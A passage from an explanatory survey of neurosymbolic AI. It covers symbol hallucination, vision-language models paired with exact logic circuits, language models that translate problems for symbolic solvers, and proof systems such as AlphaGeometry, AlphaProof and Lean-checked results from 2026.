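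Stein and colleagues attribute this to the trained networks overfitting to peculiarities of their data set. In one example, the last of five digits looks like a 1 but is labelled 2. Gemini read it as a 1 and Scallop as a 2, and the researchers suggest that Scallop's network may have memorised the image. The network may also have learned from other examples how people in this data set write a 2, which would be useful for reading their handwriting.

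In a specialised field, a small amount of concept supervision can help more than general pretraining. In a medical case study, *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that an extractor trained for the task with only 1% of the concept labels did significantly better on a new kind of image than DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. Stein and colleagues accept that specialised fields may need further training, and recommend starting it from a pretrained model.

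### Symbol hallucination

Stein and colleagues also checked how often Scallop's symbols were correct on the questions that Scallop got right and Gemini with prompting got wrong. The share was 0.00 for family relationships, 0.16 for leaves and 0.14 for CLEVR. They use the term symbol hallucination for reaching the right answer from wrong symbols. It includes reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols can lead to the right answer.

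Much of the zero score for family relationships is due to a faulty program, which in some cases cannot derive an answer from the true facts. A system can then answer correctly only if it gets a fact wrong. In one example, Gemini extracted the correct facts from the text, but the program could not derive an answer from them. Scallop's network added the false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then reached the correct answer.

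The leaf data has no labels for the symbols, so the researchers paid ten people to judge 45 of Scallop's predictions about leaf edges, shapes and textures. The judges rejected 58.8% of the edge predictions, 60.0% of the shape predictions and 46.7% of the texture predictions. Agreement among the judges was only moderate on edges and shapes and almost absent on textures, so the texture judgements are weak evidence of whether Scallop's predictions were correct.

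These shares describe only the questions that Gemini got wrong, not Scallop's symbols in general. They do show that a system can gain a lead in final accuracy from symbols that are unreliable for other purposes.

### A vision-language model with an exact circuit

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested whether a model that has learned a rule on small scenes can apply it to larger ones. Their first task is XOR on a row of handwritten zeros and ones, where the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The second is adding two handwritten numbers, and the third is checking whether all objects of the same shape in a picture also have the same colour. The images contain three, five or seven objects, or numbers with that many digits.

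The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, meaning that they trained it further, on 10,000 images of the smallest size labelled with the final answer. Their alternative, VLC, prompts the original model to list the symbols and passes the list to a circuit, a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" operations that computes the rule exactly. They also tried VLC with a model fine-tuned to recognise the symbols in the smallest images, and adapted Prism and ViperGPT to the same tasks:

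| Task and size | Fine-tuned on answers | Prism | ViperGPT | VLC, prompted | VLC, fine-tuned on symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, 3 digits | 99.8% | 51.1% | 85.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| XOR, 5 digits | 46.6% | 50.2% | 45.4% | 72.8% | 90.5% |
| XOR, 7 digits | 52.0% | 50.5% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 83.8% |
| Addition, 3 digits | 79.7% | 50.2% | 19.7% | 54.6% | 86.5% |
| Addition, 5 digits | 2.5% | 46.2% | 1.9% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
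| Addition, 7 digits | 1.4% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 52.1% | 53.1% |
| Shapes, 3 objects | 100.0% | 58.3% | 96.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Shapes, 5 objects | 64.3% | 55.1% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Shapes, 7 objects | 57.8% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 92.2% | 97.4% |

Guessing gives 50% on XOR, so the model fine-tuned on answers had learned nothing that carried over from three digits to five. Larger versions, with up to 32 billion parameters, also stayed near 50% on five digits when they answered directly.

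Fine-tuning on answers did carry over well on the shapes task with a different model, InternVL3.5, which scored 95.3% on five objects and 97.7% on seven. Its XOR accuracy still fell to chance, while VLC scored 95.4% on five digits and 87.4% on seven.

ViperGPT's programs were correct, but its object detector failed to pick out the digits in the addition images. Prism's poor XOR scores are partly due to the test's prompt, which required its language model to output only "True" or "False". A model that could write out intermediate steps might have done better.

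An ordinary Python program for XOR gave almost the same results as the circuit, so the circuit itself is not essential. The results depend on a person supplying the exact rule. When Chen and colleagues prompted a language model with 7 billion parameters to write the rules as logical formulas, its valid formulas matched the correct XOR rule on 80% of possible inputs and the correct addition rule on fewer than 1%.

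### Why final accuracy follows recognition

The circuit makes no errors of its own, so the answer is right whenever every symbol is right. Chen and colleagues found that, for three-digit addition, the prompted model read all the digits correctly in 54.5% of images and VLC got 54.6% of the sums right. The two figures are almost equal because two misread digits rarely leave a sum unchanged.

On XOR, final accuracy was higher than recognition accuracy:

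| Digits in the image | All digits read correctly | XOR correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 72.8% |
| 7 | 48.8% | 60.3% |

Misreading one digit changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, and misreading a second changes it back, so XOR is correct whenever the number of errors is even. If each of m digits is wrong independently with probability e, the chance of an even number of errors is (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵐ) / 2. For seven digits and an error rate of 10%, all digits are right 47.8% of the time and XOR is right 60.5% of the time, very close to the measured values. The additional correct answers come from errors that cancel, so they are not evidence of good recognition. As errors increase, the formula approaches 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

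The effect is larger on the shapes task, where the prompted model recognised all seven objects in 62.4% of images but VLC answered 92.2% correctly. If an image contains a red circle and a blue circle, the answer is "no", so misreading a nearby square doesn't change the answer.

Recognition also gets worse when images contain more digits. After fine-tuning on symbols, the model read all the digits correctly in 99.8% of three-digit XOR images but in only 74.9% of seven-digit ones. With the same accuracy per digit, it would have read about 99.5% of the seven-digit images correctly. On addition, the same kind of training raised VLC's accuracy by 32 points for three-digit numbers and by one point for seven-digit numbers.

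The hardest test was a driving data set like BDD-OIA, with four actions and 21 symbols. The prompted model did not get all 21 symbols right in any image. After fine-tuning on symbol labels, it did so in 37.3% of images with familiar combinations of actions and 31.9% of images with new ones. VLC with the fine-tuned model was the most accurate system on this data set, but getting every symbol right in only about one image in three is far too unreliable for driving.

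### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same tests on the strongest current models. Chen and colleagues mainly used a model from January 2025, and newer ones recognise simple images much better. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), models counted the dots in computer-generated images with fewer than 60 dots. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters gave the exact number 52% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 100%. Reading seven digits is probably easy for the newer models, so the low recognition rates above may be out of date. Counting dots does not test whether a model can apply XOR to a long row of digits without a circuit.

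Perception remains a common source of error on harder images. *Vis2State* (2026) converts a picture of a puzzle into an explicit description of its state and then runs a program on that description. Perception errors were the largest group on three of its four test sets (44.2%, 54.8% and 46.5% of errors). On the fourth, the largest group (43.6%) came from misunderstanding the puzzle's structure or rules.

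Correct perception does not guarantee a correct answer either. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, studied questions that could refer to several things in an image, such as "What colour is the mug?" when there are two mugs. Models that correctly listed all the candidates still committed to a single answer more than 95% of the time. Instructing the models to work through the evidence in a fixed order reduced this to below 13%. NS-VQA's executor avoided the problem by explicitly checking whether exactly one object was left.

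The balance between perception and reasoning errors also depends on the model and the task. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes measuring it by counting how many of a model's mistakes disappear when it receives better visual information, and how many disappear when a stronger model reasons over what the original model perceived.

### Household agents

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, separated perception from rules in simulated robots that do household tasks, such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records facts such as "the wineglass is on the kitchen table". The system accepts an object's recorded location only if several viewpoints or a successful action support it.

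A language model then plans without any images. Hand-written rules specify what must be true before each action and what the action changes, so a robot cannot put a glass into a closed dishwasher. At each step, the system blocks every word that would not lead to a permitted action, and a search procedure compares possible plans by how close they come to the goal.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters in two simulators. The table compares the full system with models that chose each action directly from the current image:

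| | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Full system, 27 billion | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct, 27 billion | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

In ALFWorld, the 27-billion-parameter model reached 32.3% with the action rules but no search and 29.2% with search but no rules, so the result depended on using both.

Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failure of the full system to the first stage that made success impossible. Averaged over the three model sizes, the system failed to build a correct description of the scene in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. It had a usable description but still missed the goal in only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks. Typical errors involved small objects with little contrast, such as a fork blending into a tabletop. In other cases, the agent searched many likely places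 and ran out of steps before it found the object.

This concentration of errors follows partly from the design. The rules exclude impossible actions, and the benchmarks supply the goal in symbolic form, so the system cannot misunderstand an instruction. The robot also carries out the plan without looking again, so one missed object at the start can make the whole plan fail.

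## Language models that write problems for a symbolic solver, 2022–2026

Most problems reach a computer as ordinary text, which has to be translated before a solver can work on it. Since 2022 researchers have used language models for this translation, called formalisation. The model writes down the facts, the rules and the question, and a separate program computes the answer. In DeepProbLog a programmer writes the rules once for a whole task, but here the model writes new rules for every problem, so its mistakes can affect the rules as well as the symbols.

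### One puzzle from text to answer

Take a short puzzle: "A shelf holds three books. The blue book is to the right of the yellow book. The red book is leftmost. Which book is in the middle?" A typical system handles it like this:

1. The prompt shows the language model a few puzzles with finished translations, followed by the new one. The model numbers the positions from the left. It writes that yellow, blue and red each have the value 1, 2 or 3, that the three values differ, that blue > yellow, and that red = 1. The question becomes "which book has the value 2?"
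2. The solver reads the translation. Suppose the model has written "blue > yelow". The solver has no variable with that name and returns an error message.
3. The system sends the faulty translation and the error message back to the model, which corrects the spelling.
4. The solver searches for values that satisfy every constraint. Three books can stand in six orders. The constraint red = 1 leaves two of them, and blue > yellow leaves only red, yellow, blue.
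5. The system turns the result back into words: the yellow book is in the middle.

The model never works out the order, and the solver has no access to the English text. If the model writes blue < yellow by mistake, the solver correctly derives the order red, blue, yellow and returns the wrong book. The model might also leave out the condition that the values differ, which the puzzle doesn't mention because readers know that two books can't stand in the same place. Three assignments then satisfy the constraints. The middle book is blue in one and yellow in another, and the third has no middle book, so the constraints don't determine the answer.

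### From Python programs to theorem provers

The method grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in words before it answers. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. Asked how many were left, the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them and answered 62 instead of 74.

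PAL has the model write its steps as a Python program and leaves the calculation to Python. The gain was largest on GSM-Hard, a version of the GSM8K school-level word problems in which one number per problem is replaced with a random number of up to seven digits. Gao and colleagues compared 25 chains of thought for the same problems with small and large numbers. In 16 cases the steps were nearly identical, so the model had mostly failed at arithmetic. Python fixes these errors, but it would still run a program that subtracts returned loaves from the stock instead of adding them.

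A model that writes a Python program still has to plan the solution, because the program must list the steps in the right order. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement. Its model writes only the equations and constraints, and Z3, a solver developed by Microsoft, finds the values. On GSM-Sys, the GSM8K problems that call for systems of equations, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 46.5%. The score rose to 54.5% when the language model wrote constraints and solved them in words, and to 69.4% when Z3 solved them. Stating the problem formally therefore helped a little by itself, and the solver added more.

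*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used four solvers for different kinds of problem and added the repair step from the puzzle above. One of the four was Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, which has variables and can express "all" and "some". *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used only Prover9. It has the model write ten translations, runs each one, and returns the most common verdict: true, false or uncertain.

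| System | Language model | Test | Chain of thought | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Codex | GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| PAL | Codex | GSM-Hard | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| SatLM | Codex | GSM-Sys | 46.5% | 69.4% |
| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Logic-LM | GPT-4 | AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| LINC | GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3% | 72.5% |

FOLIO contains arguments that experts wrote in natural English, and AR-LSAT contains logic questions from the American law school admission test. LINC scored slightly below chain of thought on FOLIO, but the difference was not statistically significant. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated facts and rules in short sentences, LINC with GPT-4 and Prover9 reached 98.3%, 26 points above chain of thought.

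Logic-LM scored 43.0% on the law school questions, but its solver accounts for only 19.6 of those points. Of GPT-4's translations, 32.6% ran, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The other points came from chain-of-thought answers, which Logic-LM used whenever a translation failed to run.

### How the advantage changed with newer models

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o. On GSM8K, chain of thought now beat Python programs, 94.6% to 87.7%. On GSM-Hard, the best solver version still led, 78.0% to 69.1%, but the lead was 9 points, down from 38 with Codex. The prompts differed, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

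The solver kept a large advantage on Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, with which pet, drink and other features. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with puzzle size, and six houses with six features each allow 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of these puzzles by chain of thought and 71.7% by writing constraints for a Python solver. Even CodeLlama, a much smaller model with 13 billion parameters, solved 35.2% with the solver. When the prompt lacked an example that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence, GPT-4o with Python solved only 38.1%, partly because it tended to write its own step-by-step procedure instead of stating the constraints.

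He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem requires a lot of search and states most of the information needed to solve it. They did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps before answering, so GPT-4o's weakness on large puzzles is poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Translations that do not run

Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of the formulas from StarCoder+ (a small open model), 24% of those from GPT-3.5 and 13% of those from GPT-4. The most common mistake was using one name in two incompatible ways. For example, Prover9 rejects a translation that contains both Summer(July4), where "summer" is a property of a date, and Loves(Alex, Summer), where it is a thing that Alex loves.

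Pan and colleagues measured how many of GPT-4's translations ran, and how many of those led to the right answer, before and after repair:

| Test | Ran at first | Right, of those that ran | Ran after repair | Right, of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.0% | 83.2% | 100.0% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 79.6% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0% | 87.6% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
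| FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 60.0% | 39.8% | 58.8% |

Almost every translation ran on the three tests with computer-generated or otherwise simple wording. Repair helped on the other two, but it did not make the translations that ran more accurate, because error messages give information only about grammar, not meaning.

The target language also affects the error rate. In He and Wang's tests on GSM-Hard, GPT-4o, given no example in the prompt, wrote Prolog programs that gave the right answer 49% of the time on the first attempt and 71% after up to ten attempts. The accuracy of its Python programs rose from 75% to 76%. He and Wang suggest that models write better Python because they have trained on far more of it.

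In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) compared solver languages by having GPT-4o-mini translate the same problems for Pyke, a rule engine with Python-like syntax, and for answer set programming. PrOntoQA problems use invented words, as in "Wren is a tumpus" and "Each tumpus is a wumpus". Beiser and Penz also varied the example translation in the prompt. One version replaced names such as "wumpus" with p1, p2 and p3. Others kept the names, marked the translation as program code, or added comments quoting the original sentences.

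| Example translation in the prompt | PrOntoQA, Pyke | PrOntoQA, answer sets | ProofWriter, Pyke | ProofWriter, answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| Original names | 75.4% | 70.4% | 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Original names, marked as code | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with comments | 91.0% | 95.6% | 58.0% | 69.8% |

The largest difference Beiser and Penz report, 53.2 points, is between meaningless names and commented code within answer set programming. The best versions of each language differ by only about 2 points on PrOntoQA and 12 on ProofWriter, so names and comments have a larger effect than the choice of language. A solver treats p1 and "wumpus" alike, but a language model translates more accurately when the names match the text. Beiser and Penz expect stronger models to narrow these differences. They also ran Logic-LM's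 original notation for ProofWriter with GPT-4o-mini, and none of the 600 translations was valid.

### Translations that run but mean something else

In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve. The constraint is valid, so the solver raises no error. The table of repair results gives a rough measure of how common such mistakes are. All of GPT-4's PrOntoQA translations ran, but 16.8% led to wrong answers, as did about a fifth of the FOLIO translations that ran and 40% of those for AR-LSAT. The solvers make no errors of their own, so the wrong answers come from mistakes in the translations or the answer keys. The answer keys contain some mistakes, and Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of FOLIO's 204 problems for this reason.

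Statements written for proof checkers (see the next section) can fail in the same way. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed 145 rejected translations of mathematical statements and confirmed 132 as translation errors. Some were true by definition, and others contained assumptions that nothing can satisfy, so any conclusion follows from them. Some natural-language sentences are ambiguous, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out, so they have no single correct translation.

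One safeguard is to have the solver check whether the translated statements contradict one another. Tran (2026), in *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested how well this works on questions about the order of events. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, turns the text into a graph of events and time intervals, and a symbolic engine reasons over the graph. The system computes a warning signal from contradictions in the graph and an estimate of the language model's uncertainty.

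The system answered every question correctly on the two data sets that supplied events and times explicitly, where the language model alone scored 56.3% and 46.8%. On TimeX-NLI, where the text states the times only partly, the system scored 75.1%, compared with 68.4% without the warning signal. On TRACIE, a set of short stories that leave most of the timing implicit, it scored 50.2%, within a fraction of a point of the language model alone. All 249 errors on the stories were false negatives, and the warning signal stayed low throughout.

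The signal stayed low because the graphs were wrong but consistent. Suppose a story reads: "Maya cancelled the picnic. It had been raining since dawn." If the model records the events in the order of the sentences, the graph places the start of the rain after the cancellation. Nothing else in the graph contradicts this, so the engine derives a false answer through valid steps. A contradiction check catches a mistake only when it conflicts with another part of the translation, which happened more often on TimeX-NLI.

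Tran concludes that representation, not reasoning, limits these systems. The story results support the claim about representation, though they come from one language model and one author's system. The perfect scores are weaker evidence that reasoning is not a limit, because an exact engine with complete input should score 100%.

### Facts that no one wrote down

A translation can be accurate sentence by sentence and still omit a fact the proof needs. Olausson and colleagues give the example of two premises, that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 translated the rule as applying to any person x and any book y. No formula states that Harry is a person, so the conclusion that he gains knowledge does not follow, and Prover9 correctly returned "uncertain".

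These are again prerequisite rules and the open-ended exceptions of the qualification problem. The language model now has to supply them for each problem, and it often has the knowledge but leaves them out because the text does not state them.

Translation can also lose information that the text states, by packing it into one symbol. GPT-4 translated the statement that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician into a single property, NaziGermanPolitician, from which Prover9 cannot derive that Schmidt was German. Inconsistent names have the same effect. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) notes that a solver treats *like* and *likes* as unrelated predicates, so a rule about one never applies to a fact about the other.

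Translating problems for a symbolic solver lowers accuracy most where the text relies most on shared knowledge. On EntailmentBank, whose questions require chains of inference in everyday language, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% when it wrote Prolog, according to He and Wang. They attribute the gap to Prolog programs that left out rules implicit in the wording.

Missing facts tend to make the solver answer "uncertain" rather than give a wrong "true" or "false". On FOLIO, LINC with GPT-4 answered "uncertain" 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, while chain of thought was right 81% of the time. But LINC correctly identified only 60% of the true and false cases, compared with 75% for chain of thought. In some settings, such as checking a contract, a system that reports when it cannot derive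 an answer may be more useful than one that is right slightly more often.

Models sometimes supply missing knowledge while translating a problem for the solver. In one problem from Ye and colleagues, the model worked out that "animals" meant the chickens and cows together, and in another it added that red is a primary colour. Whether a model does this depends on the problem, and the solver cannot detect which facts are missing.

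### Voting, pruning and translating back

The simplest defence against translation errors is to take a vote among several translations, as LINC does. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each translation independently leads to the right one with probability 0.7. A majority of three translations is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. If each translation is right with probability only 0.4, voting lowers the probability to 0.352. Voting therefore helps with occasional errors but reduces accuracy when most translations share a misreading.

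A solver can also discard some bad translations before the vote. Z3 detects when constraints contradict each other, such as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, and when they allow several answers. SatLM gives no answer in these cases. On GSM-Sys it answered 90.0% of the questions and got 77.1% of those right, while Python programs answered 95.8% and got 45.2% of those right.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas. The model first drafts several plans in ordinary language, each listing the objects, variables and constraints, and then writes one program per plan. Varying the plans gives different readings of the problem, whereas varying the code directly produces more syntax errors. The system keeps only the programs for which exactly one answer option fits, and chooses the answer by a vote among them. On the law school questions, it reached 78.4% with GPT-4 and 78.0%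 with GPT-4o without a chain-of-thought fallback. The best earlier solver systems in the paper's comparison reached 53.3% and 46.8%.

In the book puzzle, this method would discard the translation that lets two books share a place, because it allows several answers. It would keep the translation that reverses left and right, because that one has exactly one answer, so only the vote could remove it. The method also depends on knowing that exactly one option is correct, which is rarely the case outside exams.

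*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checks a translation into logic without a known correct answer to compare it with. The model formalises a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again without access to the original. Z3 then searches for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent; otherwise, a language model judges which of the three steps changed the meaning, and the system redoes that step and those after it.

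They applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with two much newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for only 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. Because a disagreement can arise in any of the three steps, these figures are not error rates for the first translation, but they show that formalising real rules remains unreliable. Repair raised agreement to between 79% and 86% when one model did everything, and to 91% and 95% when Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's work.

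Agreement between the two formulas is useful evidence that a rule's meaning was preserved, but it doesn't guarantee it. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and judged that the meaning had changed in about 16% of the rules with equivalent formulas. It judged that the meaning had changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed. This model also makes mistakes, particularly on legal wording. The check can't detect a condition missing from the first formula if the back-translation leaves it out too, because the second formula then matches the first.

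No repair method worked on 26 of the rules. Many suspended a duty under some condition. The back-translation restated this exception as a positive rule, which the model then formalised with the opposite meaning. Others needed a concept for which the formal vocabulary had no symbol, so the two formulas used different substitutes. The researchers had drafted this vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates by hand, extended it with a language model and then corrected the result.

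## Networks that propose and symbolic checkers that verify, 2024–2026

A solver cannot check whether a language model has translated a problem correctly, so one wrong constraint leads to a wrong answer. In several of the best-known hybrid systems since 2024, the network instead proposes a step or a whole solution, and a symbolic program checks it against exact rules. If the program rejects the proposal, the network tries again, so a wrong guess adds time but does not make the final answer wrong.

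Checking each step as it is produced keeps errors from accumulating. A network that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a fifty-step argument without a mistake only 7.7% of the time. If a checker immediately rejects every faulty step, the same network needs an average of 1/0.95 attempts per step, or about 53 attempts to produce fifty valid steps. This is an underestimate, because a valid step can still lead to a dead end, which the checker does not detect. The length of the search therefore depends on how well the network chooses steps.

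### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a language model and a deduction engine that take turns. In a simple case, the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too:

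1. The deduction engine applies its rules to the given facts until it can derive nothing new. It does not reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and suggests one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with the new point. It now has BD = DC as well as AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Their sides match, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

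If the engine had failed again, the model would have suggested another point, up to a limit of 16 rounds. A problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, took three extra points. A bad suggestion adds irrelevant facts and uses up time, but it can't make the proof wrong, because everything the engine derives about the new point is true.

The engine applies rules about lines, angles and circles by forward chaining, like the burglar alarm program in the opening section. A second component handles algebra by writing each equality as a row of a table and combining the rows. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because the first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d. The two components alternate until neither finds anything new, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

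Very few human geometry proofs are in computer-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own training data. They drew nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a random diagram contains the triangle with equal sides and the midpoint D, for example, the engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal. The derivation uses D, but the conclusion mentions only A, B and C, so the system moves D from the problem into the solution, as a construction for the language model to learn. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contain at least one such construction.

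The test consisted of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. Google DeepMind estimates that the average human gold medallist would solve 25.9 of them, a figure converted from contest scores.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs in words | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure and the best earlier system | 10 |
| Geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
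| The same, with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with constructions from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 problems without any network. Adding the trained model raised the total to 25, while adding expert-written heuristics instead raised it only to 18. The model also benefited from training on proofs that used only the engine's deductions. When Trinh and colleagues trained it only on proofs with auxiliary constructions, the system solved 21 problems. In a separate test, reducing the number of alternatives it pursued at once from 512 to 8 also lowered the total to 21.

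The comparison with people is rough because AlphaGeometry received the problems in a specialised language, which can express about 75% of the IMO's geometry problems and excludes those about inequalities. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that a later version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. That version also used Google's language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language, a step towards a fully automatic system.

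### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof covers other areas of mathematics and works in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, which makes the final check, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. People usually write Lean proofs with commands called tactics, which change the list of goals left to prove. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for instance, one tactic assumes "P and Q", another splits the goal into Q and P, and a third proves both from the assumption.

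Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat theorem proving in Lean as a single-player game. The network reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or a new state. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, explores the most promising states further. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part must be proved, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest.

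AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and proved theorems. For the main stage of training, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes. Mistranslations did little damage at this stage, because AlphaProof could still practise on a statement that differed from the original problem.

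A mistranslation does matter in a test. On 50 representative IMO problems, the translator produced a correct statement 60% of the time, but only 33% in combinatorics. Experts therefore wrote the Lean statements for the 2024 IMO by hand as soon as the problems came out. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

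At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

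During those days the system went on training. It generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learned from its attempts to prove them. The results on older problems show how far computing time can replace better guesses. They are given here in time on TPUs, Google's AI chips:

| Average computing time per problem | Past IMO problems without geometry | Putnam problems (university contest) |
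|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with 500 days, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. Hubert and colleagues note that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones.

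### The Lean-checked proofs of 2026

Later systems moved checking from the middle of the search to the end. In July 2025 a general OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language. It used no tools, code or Lean, according to a post archived by the Lean community. In May 2026 another general-purpose model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or build software to guide it through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it.

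Reading proofs is slow, and their number soon grew. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes a new workflow in which the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up as papers, and it then translated each argument into Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices.

In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that this proof also had a Lean certificate. On 6 October OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems the model had attempted. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and 27% as solved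 in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them.

On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. A model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day.

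Anthropic followed on 30 November with four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), an internal Claude model found the results and Lean checked the proofs. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. Checking the proofs did not settle whether the algorithm endangers the encryption standards now in use. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group had to judge that, and concluded that the algorithm does not break the two main US standards.

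### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

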